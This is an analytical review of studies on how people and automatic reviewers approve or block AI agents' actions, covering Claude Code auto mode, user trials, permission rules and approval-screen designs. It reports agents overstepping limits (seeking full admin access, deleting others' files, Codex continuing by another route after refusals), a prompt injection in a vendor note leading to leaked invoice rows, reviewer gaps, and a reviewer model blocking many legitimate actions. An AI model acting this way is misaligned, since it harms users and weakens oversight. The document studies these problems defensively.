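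### How users answered the prompts

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users approved 93% of Claude Code's prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The rise could mean that Claude's proposals improved or that users paid less attention, and the approval rate alone can't show which.

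Users rejected 39% of Claude's plans, the outlines it presents before it starts editing. Anthropic takes the difference between this rate and the rate for commands as a sign that people think about plans but click through commands. Plans do have advantages for a reader, since one plan can cover many commands and describes the work at a level the developer cares about. But the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch harmful plans, because a user may reject a harmless plan in favor of a different approach. The option for doing so, "No, keep planning" in Anthropic's *Permission modes*, continues the conversation.

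Many users changed their settings to get fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every command and another 43% had rules almost as broad, such as allowing any Python program. About 62% of users had turned prompts off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

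A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval prompts turned off. In those sessions, an automatic reviewer only has to be better than no review, which is much easier than outperforming someone who reads every command.

### What the automatic reviewer does

The reviewer is a second model. According to Anthropic, it receives the user's messages and the actions Claude proposes, but not Claude's explanations or the results of earlier actions, so Claude can't persuade it to approve a bad step. When Anthropic also gave the reviewer the explanations and results, it became worse at judging overreach.

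The reviewer blocks actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment, unless the user has authorized them. An action isn't authorized just because it relates to the user's goal. If someone asks Claude to "clean up old branches", the reviewer should block a mass deletion on the shared server, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. When an Anthropic employee asked for read-only access to billing data, Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control, and the reviewer blocked it. Some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, stay blocked even if the user asks for them, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

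When the check blocks an action, Claude normally looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Users' own rules about which actions Claude must ask about or never take still apply. However, auto mode suspends the broadest "allow" rules, which would otherwise let commands skip the check.

On August 14, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Users who had already chosen another default kept it, though Claude Code might ask them once whether to switch. According to the current documentation, auto mode is now the default on every plan for sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor, but sessions still start in manual mode for organizations that use Anthropic's settings for US health privacy law.

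Anthropic announced in an update dated October 22 that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on the same three plans. The company says the data in its August article is specifically about Claude Code. A good record with programmers' commands doesn't show how well the check handles actions such as sending mail or making payments, where whether something is a mistake may depend on the user's plans or relationships.

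### The trial with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's main evidence is a controlled trial with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior mattered. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it caused no harm. The automatic reviewer judged the same commands.

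The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), and the automatic reviewer blocked 937 (89%). The reviewer blocked 800 that the testers approved, while the testers refused only 6 that the reviewer allowed.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a refusal from either the testers or the automatic reviewer were enough to stop a command, together they would catch 137 + 6 + 800 = 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is only about half a percentage point more than the reviewer would catch alone. The testers caught about 5% of the commands that the reviewer missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked, so the commands it missed seem to have been harder for people too.

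If each block instead prompted the tester for a final decision, and testers answered as they did in the trial, they would approve 800 of the 937 blocked commands and stop only 137. Real prompts after a block would be rarer and could carry a warning, so people would probably do better. Still, this estimate is a reason to send blocks back to Claude first, and to keep the most dangerous actions blocked even when a user would click "Allow".

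Testers also did worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automatic check's rate stayed flat. Some of the testers' drop may reflect a change in who was being measured, since people who click quickly reach 50 prompts sooner. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing of the swapped prompt at random, or how many testers were in each group. Fatigue can't fully explain why testers approved dangerous commands, since they approved about five in six even early in a session.

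All these rates are below 21%, the point at which asking stopped being worthwhile in the earlier calendar example, but that cutoff was based on invented values.

### How far the trial's result applies

The testers had nothing of their own at stake. Deleting a stranger's practice files is less alarming than deleting your own work, and someone paid to complete a coding task has a reason to keep it moving. The students in the app store experiment also risked no harm, yet they did far better at first. But they knew which permissions to reject, whereas nobody had told Anthropic's testers to look for dangerous commands. Everyday users don't get such instructions either, so the trial may resemble normal use in that respect. The testers may also have been more careful than usual because they knew someone was evaluating them.

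Anthropic was also studying its own product. It has a commercial interest in agents that work for hours without stopping, and it reports that auto mode users at companies complete about 25% more code changes. The vendor recorded the testers' answers, which gives some protection against bias. But the choice of dangerous commands matters just as much, because a reviewer will do well on a test of the kinds of danger its designers had in mind.

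The article gives no needless refusal rate for the trial, but Anthropic's March report gives one from another setting, where the reviewer blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work. Combining this with the trial's 89% gives a d' of about 3.9. For people, combining the 13.6% with a rough needless refusal rate of 3%, the share of everyday prompts that users refuse, gives a d' of about 0.8. Both values are approximate because each combines results from different groups and, for the reviewer, different versions. But the gap is large enough that moderate errors wouldn't reverse it, as long as the dangerous actions are as obvious as those in the trial.

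Even a reviewer that rarely blocks harmless actions can produce many false alarms. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous and the reviewer has the error rates in the March report, which found that it missed 17% of dangerous actions. Out of 10,000 actions, it would stop about 8 of the 10 dangerous ones and also block about 40 harmless ones. If every block interrupted the user, most interruptions would be false alarms, much like the SSL warnings that people learned to click past. In auto mode, Claude usually just has to find another way after a false alarm.

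Anthropic reports that about 10% of recent Claude Code sessions at the software company Gusto included at least one block, and calls this evidence that the reviewer is "doing real work". The figure is weak evidence because it doesn't show how many of those blocks were correct.

### Careful users and average users

The trial measured an average across testers, which may hide large differences between them. If 15% of testers read every prompt and caught 90% of dangerous commands, while everyone else caught none, the average would be 13.5%, almost the same as if every tester caught about one in seven. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the trial can't distinguish these possibilities. If the first is closer to the truth, a careful minority already does about as well as the automatic check.

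Anthropic made a similar distinction in March. It called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had turned prompts off, but "arguably a regression" for those who reviewed every action carefully. It also warned that auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". The later articles emphasize the average user more, but Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

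*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a later survey of 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time.

If nearly half of Anthropic's testers had read their prompts carefully, they should have caught far more than 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. The survey respondents may have differed from Anthropic's testers. The survey relied on volunteers who used a range of products, and some probably had strong views on the subject. People may also overestimate how carefully they read. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. Another said he wouldn't read anything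 if he had three hours to deliver something.

The practitioners' attention also depended on the request. In the survey, 76.6% said they looked more closely at an agent's requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. A smaller share, 30.8%, said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. If these self-reports are accurate, the testers might have caught more of the dangerous commands when working in their own employers' systems.

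A careful person could catch more dangerous commands by also checking what the automatic reviewer allows, but this would be very hard to sustain in daily work. If such a person had caught half of the 116 dangerous commands that the reviewer missed in the trial, the two together would have caught 94.5%. But in the example with 10,000 actions, fewer than 2 of the 10 dangerous ones get past the reviewer, so the person would have to find about one bad action in 6,000, far rarer than the targets people missed in the visual searches. It is more realistic to let the reviewer handle routine actions and to write "ask" rules for a few important ones, such as any change to a live database.

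Automatic blocks can also leave users unsure what the agent did next. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who had refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex stopped asking but continued by another route, and he couldn't tell whether the new route respected the limits he had in mind. The researchers suggest letting users choose between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. Auto mode has the same ambiguity, since Claude also looks for another way after a block. Anthropic instructs Claude not to try to get around the restriction, but this works only if the model complies.

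### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. All came from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model rated each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a company's live database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

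This comparison avoids the artificial setting of the trial, but it has a selection problem because the percentages cover only flagged sessions. Suppose there are 100,000 sessions of each kind. The safety systems flag 1,000 manual sessions, of which 63 contain serious harm, and 3,000 auto mode sessions, of which 72 do. The shares are 6.3% and 2.4%, as in Anthropic's data, but auto mode has caused serious harm more often. The comparison would be sounder if Anthropic also published how many sessions of each kind there were and how many it flagged.

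Users had also chosen their own mode. Auto mode was still a preview and didn't become generally available until July. People working on important systems may have stayed with manual approval because Anthropic recommended it for such work, and their mistakes would have been more serious in either mode. Randomly assigning similar users to the two modes would deal with this problem.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the reviewer by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the reviewer, and its miss rate then fell from 12% to 7% across all the attacks, including a set that Anthropic had never seen. Anthropic points out that these attacks were designed to find failures, so 7% isn't an estimate for ordinary use. The test didn't include people, so it can't show whether they would have caught more or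 fewer of the attacks.

### When the user's request is vague

Overreach can be harder to recognize than the commands in the trial, because the same action may be right for one user and wrong for another. In the March report, the reviewer missed about nine of 52 real cases (17%) in which Claude had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. With such a small sample, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

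*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first independent evaluation of auto mode, used a harder test than Anthropic's. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, contains 128 requests about software operations, each with a clear purpose but unclear limits on what the agent may change or how much risk it may take. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went too far, compared with Anthropic's figure of 17%. The paper attributes the difference to the type of work and doesn't regard the two results as contradictory. Because the instructions were deliberately ambiguous, the 81.0% figure isn't a general failure rate.

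In November 2026, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) retested a newer version of Claude Code on the same requests. Its reviewer allowed 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions and blocked 19 of 52 authorized ones. That is a catch rate of 46%, a needless refusal rate of 37% and a d' of only about 0.2, which means the reviewer could barely tell out-of-scope actions from authorized ones on these requests. The automatic reviewers in Codex and Qwen Code, a coding agent from the Chinese company Alibaba, missed even larger shares of their own agents' out-of-scope actions.

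The reviewers often lacked a fact they needed. Of 143 out-of-scope actions across the three products, 132 broke limits that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had looked up. In one example, the user asked an agent to delete old files from a range of experiments but didn't say whose. The agent proposed deleting another person's files, and the reviewer allowed it. When a sentence was added limiting the job to the user's own files, the reviewer blocked the same action.

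Yang and colleagues then added a statement of the missing limits to each request and had the reviewers judge the recorded actions again.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions allowed, before and after | Authorized actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

Both kinds of error fell in all three products, so the reviewers were not just refusing more often. The "before" figure for Claude Code differs from the original 54% because its reviewer was inconsistent, missing 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions on different occasions.

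The statements also helped the agents. When the researchers gave them the limits at the start and had them redo all the tasks, none of the three proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. Claude Code completed 94% of tasks correctly, up from 25%.

A stronger reviewing model was less useful. When one of Anthropic's more capable models reviewed the actions, the number it missed fell from 10 to 1, which, taken alone, would look like a large improvement. But the model had refused to give a verdict on any action that needed a closer look, and Claude Code treats a missing verdict as a block. In a separate set of 224 authorized actions, needless blocks rose from 23 to 134.

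These results bear on Wang and colleagues' argument that people must stay involved because some relevant information is never in the request. The user who wrote the request about old files knows whose files they meant. With manual approval, that knowledge helps only if they read the right prompt closely enough to notice a colleague's name. If they state the limit at the start, both the agent and the reviewer can use it throughout the task. The user makes one decision while thinking about the job, much as they do when reviewing a plan.

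The experiment probably makes this look easier than it is. Yang and colleagues took the limits from the benchmark's answer key, so the statements were complete and correct. Real users will forget some limits and may not discover others until the agent reaches the relevant step. An agent could ask about missing limits, but the researchers didn't measure how often it would need to, and frequent questions would bring back the problem auto mode was meant to solve.

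### Limiting the damage from missed actions

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a commentary on Anthropic's article, Willison (2026) accepts that an automatic check is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he points to the 11% of dangerous commands that the reviewer allowed in the trial. He is more worried about attackers who hide instructions in material that an agent reads, and he wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about its defenses against such attacks. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, so that safety depends less on spotting every bad action.

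Public reports of damage to files show why access matters. Of the 290 reports analyzed in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 97 concerned Claude Code, more than any other product. The study lacks data on how much people used each product, so it can't compare failure rates. In 42% of the cases with actual or demonstrated harm, the damage extended beyond the project the agent was working on. Where the researchers could tell whether losses were recoverable, 40% of cases involved at least some permanent loss, and recovery was easy in only 31%.

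The reports don't clearly show whether people or software are better reviewers. Besides the automatic approvals described earlier, problems with user review included uninformative prompts, which appeared in 31 reports. Weaknesses in the products' own safeguards contributed to accidents in 218 reports, some of which also involved user review. The researchers collected the reports between February 2024 and March 2026, so nearly all of them predate auto mode and can't show whether it has reduced such accidents. People are also more likely to report a wiped drive than a near miss, so the typical failure may be less severe than the reports suggest.

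The same researchers built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes separately until the user accepts them. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agent noticed the damage and undid it. In the other three, the changes were still held separately, so the user could reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it and needed fewer answers from the user.

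A reviewer can also judge what a command has done instead of what it appears to do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same command can delete temporary files in one project and source code in another, depending on instructions stored elsewhere. Their system, Caper, therefore runs each command in an isolated workspace and gives an automatic reviewer a short report of the files the command changed, the protected data it read and the connections it attempted. If the reviewer refuses, Caper restores the workspace to its earlier state.

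Wu and colleagues tested Caper and six existing systems on 102 tasks with harm hidden inside a tool. Under Caper, 7.8% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with at least 35.3% under each of the other systems, one of which was auto mode with a different reviewing model. Caper blocked only 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. Caper must be able to undo the commands it tries out, so it disables network access while it runs them. Actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email, still need a decision beforehand.

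## Ordinary users supervising an everyday assistant

Anthropic's trial tested people on shell commands, which most users of a mail or travel assistant have never typed. Requests from a mail or travel assistant should be easier to judge, because anyone can understand "buy a lounge pass". *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 US residents from outside the software industry, who supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day. The study took them about 11 minutes.

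### One day and 18 actions

The assistant handled mail and the calendar in the morning, arranged a trip to the airport in the afternoon and finished the travel plans in the evening. Eleven of its 18 actions were needed for what the user had asked, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages. The screen described every action in plain words, with the amount, recipient or data involved.

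Yan compared three designs:

- In the first, 34 people allowed or refused each of the 18 actions.
- In the second, 44 people worked with an automatic reviewer, a model that had judged each action in advance. It let eight actions run and passed ten to the user.
- In the third, 35 people began by setting four standing rules. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions, such as searching the inbox, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

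| | Approval of every action | Automatic review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than people with the automatic reviewer, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

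The weaker protection brought no clear gain elsewhere. Participants completed 94.1% of the required actions when they approved everything and 96.9% with automatic review. Completion was also high under standing rules, although "never" rules blocked 11 of that group's 385 required actions. The rules cut prompts by about 40%, but the time saving was too uncertain to count as a real difference. Setting the rules took about half a minute per person, and Yan expects the time saved over longer use to outweigh this because the rules are set only once.

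Participants in all three groups reported high control, with no reliable difference between groups. But people with standing rules let through an average of 4.2 of the seven overreach actions, compared with 2.8 for people asked to approve every action. A company that only asked customers whether they felt in control would miss this difference in what they let through.

The automatic reviewer flagged all seven overreach actions, but it never blocked anything itself. It asked participants, who approved 46% of the overreach actions. If the software had refused all ten actions it was unsure about, it would have stopped every overreach action, but also three required ones, including the ride to the airport. One model's results on one script are weak evidence of how it would do elsewhere, but they fit the earlier estimate for Claude Code, in which handing blocked commands back to users undid most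 of the protection.

### Why most of the rules were "ask"

A standing rule prevents overreach by itself only if it settles in advance whether an action may run. Of the 140 rules that participants wrote, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Sixteen of the 35 participants chose "ask" for all four categories. As a result, 199 of the group's 245 overreach actions triggered prompts, and participants approved 133 of them. "Allow" rules let another 15 run. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, participants had approved 90% by hand.

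"Ask" was often a sensible choice. Before the simulated day, all participants said how they would want an assistant to handle two examples from each category. For spending, the examples were a small fee necessary for something they had requested and an optional extra they had not requested. In 66 of 140 cases, the people who later wrote rules gave different answers to the two examples, and 53 of those cases became "ask" rules. A rule of "allow" or "never" would have treated the fee and the extra the same way.

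Mixed categories don't fully explain why participants chose "ask". Both actions that involved private information were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without stopping anything useful. Participants couldn't know that in advance, and 23 of 35 chose "ask". Even participants with firm views often didn't turn them into rules. In 22 cases, a participant had answered "allow" to both examples or "never" to both, but chose the matching rule in only 11.

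A larger study of data sharing found a similar reluctance to give lasting answers. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked about 200 US adults what personal data an assistant could pass to tools such as a travel booking service. Participants chose "always share" for 33.8% of the requests and "never share" for 10.7%. For the rest, they decided for that occasion only and wanted the assistant to ask again. They still gave lasting answers more than twice as often as Yan's participants, perhaps because each decision concerned one kind of data and a specific request.

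Wu and colleagues propose a model that predicts a user's next answer from their past ones, with 85.1% accuracy. It could answer many of the questions that "ask" rules leave open, but it would also learn to repeat users' mistakes. When participants wrongly believed that a tool needed a piece of data, they shared it about 78% of the time.

Users might find narrower rules easier to commit to. Yan suggests that after a user approves several messages to the same person, the assistant could offer an "allow" rule for that person and keep asking about new recipients. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tested a related design that reuses an approval only within set limits. Its 16 participants were more comfortable that later operations stayed within what they intended (median rating 5 out of 5, compared with 3 for ordinary prompts). These ratings don't show whether participants would have caught more overreach.

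### Why rule-writers approved more

The people who wrote rules also approved a larger share of the overreach actions they were asked about, 66.8% compared with 40.3% in the group asked to approve every action and 46.1% in the group with automatic review. This rate counts only actions that triggered a prompt, so it can leave out people who opposed an action strongly enough to set "never". If everyone who got no prompt would have refused, the approval rate would be 133 out of 245, or 54%, which is still higher than in the other groups. The missing refusals therefore can't account for the whole difference.

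Setting rules may have made people feel they had already done their share of the checking. That is only a guess, since Yan did not ask participants why they approved particular actions.

The groups may also have differed from the start, because Yan assigned the first participants at random but later recruited more people for the standing rules group alone. Only 16 of that group's 35 members were randomly assigned. Those 16 blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action, so the later recruits did not create the gap.

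Standing rules could protect people even less in a real product, because in the experiment researchers had checked each action's category. Yan also built software that sorts tools into categories from their descriptions. In a simulation with "never" rules, the software failed to stop 14% of the tools the rules should have covered. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced this to 11% but raised needless interruptions from 4% to 7%.

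### What people refused and what they accepted

The table shows how often participants approved each overreach action when a prompt asked them about it.

| Overreach action | Approval of every action | Automatic review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
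| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |

Participants were most wary of the public post, which other people would see and which would reveal that the user was away. The students who used OpenClaw reacted similarly when it sent an email in their name. Nearly everyone accepted the call to the airport, which could do little harm and might be useful. Excluding the call raises the catch rate from 59.6% to 67.6% for people who approved everything, and from 53.9% to 60.2% for those with automatic review.

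Apart from the call and the post, the consequences of an action made surprisingly little difference to what people allowed when they had to approve every action. Eleven or twelve of these 34 people allowed each of the other five actions, whether it was a $12 insurance policy or the permanent deletion of a work record.

Approving an unrequested action isn't always a mistake, because someone may be glad of the insurance. Yan could also compare approvals with what participants had said they wanted. People in the standing rules group received 56 prompts for actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take. They approved 24 of them, and 17 of the 35 people did this at least once. Some may have changed their minds when they saw the details. Participants also had no money or real messages at stake, so they might be more careful with their own accounts.

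### Faults that a short description hides

In the simulated day, one line was enough to reveal the overreach. When an assistant writes a message, the user may want it sent but object to something in the text. *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (Zhang, Guo and Li, 2024) tested whether people notice such problems. Each of 300 US participants wrote a message for one of six situations, then compared it with an AI agent's draft that the researchers had picked because it revealed sensitive information. One draft, an update to colleagues, mentioned the user's financial hardship.

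Nearly half the participants (48%) preferred the agent's draft or thought both were good. The researchers pointed out the sensitive details only afterward, then asked how harmful it would be to reveal them. On average, participants' own messages included 15.7% of the details they considered harmful to reveal. The versions they accepted included 55.0%, or 38.4% if "both are good" doesn't count as accepting the agent's draft.

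Only 28.3% of participants rejected the agent's draft and gave privacy as a reason. Most of the others judged the drafts by qualities such as tone and catchy wording. The drafts came from older models, and newer models may reveal less private information, but a reviewer focused on tone could still overlook a leak.

Web pages can hide problems on purpose through dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate users, such as an already ticked box for sharing data. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), Tang, Chen and colleagues built 16 websites with one dark pattern each. Twenty-two people did eight tasks by themselves and eight while overseeing Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser. In the overseen tasks, they watched recordings of Operator and could pause, let the recording continue to signal approval, or skip the task if they disagreed with the agent.

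On average across the 16 designs, 72% of people avoided the manipulation when they worked alone and 85% did when they oversaw Operator. The rate was higher with Operator for ten designs, the same for four and lower for two. Only about 11 people faced each design in each condition, so one person could change a rate by about 9 percentage points.

Much of the improvement probably came from the agent. In an earlier test without human oversight, Operator had avoided 11 of the 16 dark patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. When people oversaw it, they avoided the manipulation 98% of the time on those 11 designs but only 54% of the time on the other five. People working alone avoided it 33% of the time on the same five, so a well-timed question may help, but many people are still manipulated. The hardest design for people overseeing Operator made creating an account look mandatory.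 Only 25% of them avoided it, compared with 40% of those working alone.

Oversight also narrowed people's attention. Participants said they noticed no manipulation in 66% of cases when overseeing Operator and 59% when working alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had selected, and one said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones". Thirteen had to guess why the agent made a choice, which left them less attention for the page.

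Participants often escaped a dark pattern without recognizing it. They stopped the agent because it had done something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. The same caution might also lead people to stop harmless tasks, but Tang and colleagues could not measure this because every website in the study contained a dark pattern.

### Checks that miss the fault

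People can also check an agent's work carefully and still miss its faults. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave six programming tasks to 36 people with at least basic Python skills. A coding agent wrote correct code for two of the tasks. For two others, its code had an obvious fault and failed the automatic tests. For the last two, its code had a silent fault and passed the tests. The instructions warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

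Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent faults, or 39%. They did at least one additional check in 65 of the 71 cases, so in most cases they had not relied on the tests alone. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily reveal this, and neither would a test with a canceled charge. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose the error, because the total should be zero.

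Dissanayake and colleagues traced where participants' checks failed. In 23 cases, participants made only general checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 40 cases, they examined a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of those they produced evidence of the fault. They recognized the fault in 30 and fixed it in 26. The other two successful fixes came from less targeted checks.

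Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their success. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the fault or failed to fix it, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The time they spent was a better guide. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the fault and 5.8 minutes on the others. More skilled programmers fixed 57% of silent faults, compared with 17% for beginners.

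Seeing the agent fail may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came directly after an obvious failure. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence.

Feedback may have a more lasting effect. After participants saw their results from the first three tasks, the share of silent faults they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They did additional checks about as often as before, but aimed them better. Practice could explain part of the gain. The 73 AI agent users surveyed in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) considered a failure easier to notice if they had already experienced it. They also thought more severe failures were harder to notice, which would make it harder to learn about those failures from experience.

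### Comparing catch rates across studies

Catch rates vary widely from study to study.

| Study | Bad cases among those reviewed | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Yan, automatic review | 7 of 10 | 53.9% |
| Yan, prompts from "ask" rules | 199 of 381 | 33.2% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, silent faults | 2 of 6 tasks | 39% fixed |
| App store experiment, unchanging warning | More than a third | 87%, falling to 55% |
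| Anthropic's coding trial | 1 per session | 13.6% |

The largest puzzle is why ordinary users caught about 60% of overreach while professional testers caught 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. A greater readiness to refuse doesn't seem to fully explain the gap. Yan's participants refused 5.9% of required actions when every action needed their approval. That gives a d', which measures how well people tell bad actions from good ones separately from how readily they refuse, of about 1.8, compared with roughly 0.8 for people answering Claude Code's prompts. No experiment has varied the differences between the two studies one at a time, so any explanation is an inference.

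Plain language is a likely cause. A user can understand what "Read your private messages" will do, but even a programmer may not understand what a shell command will do.

The number of prompts probably explains less. Yan's participants answered at most 18 prompts, far fewer than some of Anthropic's testers, but the testers caught few dangerous commands even early in a session.

Bad requests were also far more common in the simulated day, and people tend to be more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. In Yan's results, however, automatic review raised the share of bad requests among the prompts from 39% to 70%, and the catch rate didn't rise. The automatic reviewer may have reassured people, or rarity may matter mostly when bad requests are much scarcer than in either group.

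Participants' expectations may matter as much as any of this. Yan told them that their job was to make decisions "like supervising a new assistant". Five of the eight questions they answered beforehand described an assistant doing something the user had not asked for. Unlike Anthropic's testers, they therefore knew what kind of problem to look for and had nothing else to do.

The two catch rates also measure different things. Someone who never buys travel insurance will refuse it whether or not they notice that the assistant overstepped, and Yan's figure includes that refusal as a catch. A tester who stopped a dangerous command was more likely to have recognized the danger.

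Plain descriptions would help a person using an assistant at home, if the product provides them, but their situation is otherwise closer to the coding trial. They could therefore catch well under 60% of unwanted actions, even ones they would easily recognize as unwanted if they stopped to read.

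## Redesigning the approval screen

A plain description of a step can't reveal a problem that began several steps earlier. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an assistant to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor "summary totals only". The assistant reads a vendor's note that contains hidden instructions and copies raw invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

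The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, the assistant is allowed to send files, and the file name is ordinary. Someone who reads every word of the approval prompt still has no reason to refuse. The request breaks the user's limit only because of what the assistant put in the file earlier.

Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen for such cases, the Cumulative Consent Ledger. It follows four principles:

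- Restate the user's limit word for word, so that nobody has to remember it.
- Show the exact tool, file and recipient, and check again if any of them changes after the review.
- State the combined consequence of this step and the earlier ones. In the example, the screen says that the attachment "was built from raw invoice rows" and that sending it would transfer it to the auditor.
- Link each claim to the recorded events that support it, and show where evidence is missing.

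The information comes from a separate program that records what the assistant does, so the assistant can't alter it by writing a misleading summary. When the assistant creates a file from other files, the program marks the new file as descended from all of them. This can flag too much, because even a file that correctly contains only totals descends from the raw rows. The user may need to open the linked event, which shows that the assistant selected the raw rows rather than totals.

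### Four screens compared

To test the design, Hossain and colleagues had 80 unpaid volunteers review an assistant's requests. Each person saw one of four screens and made 12 decisions, 960 in all. Half the requests were unsafe. The last column of the table gives d', calculated from the published counts with the formula given earlier.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time | d' |
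|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 1.26 |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 1.45 |
| Details, user's limit and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 1.60 |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 1.77 |

People refused more legitimate requests as the screens became more detailed, so part of the improvement came from a greater readiness to refuse. But d' also rose at each step, which suggests that people got better at telling unsafe requests from legitimate ones. They caught 45% of the unsafe requests with the first screen and 76% with the ledger. If d' had stayed at its first-screen level, they would have caught about 57% at the ledger's needless refusal rate. By this estimate, better discrimination accounts for somewhat more than half of the gain.

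The split is rough because only 20 people used each screen. Even if all 960 decisions had been independent, the rise in d' from the first screen to the last would be slightly less than two standard errors.

The benefit of the last step, from the full log to the ledger, is statistically uncertain. Both screens contained the same facts, so this comparison isolates the effect of organizing them. After adjustment, people approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests with the ledger, but the 95% credible interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The evidence is therefore stronger for giving people more information than for organizing it as a ledger.

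The ledger also seems weak where it should help most, on violations that depend on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such unsafe requests with either screen. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain such a chain and that a diagram might work better.

The ledger doubled the time per decision compared with the short description, and raised the average workload rating from 27.3 to 43.0. People may accept that for a few important requests a day, but probably not for hundreds. The volunteers also only had to review requests, half of which were unsafe. In ordinary use, where unsafe requests are rare, people might soon stop reading the extra information.

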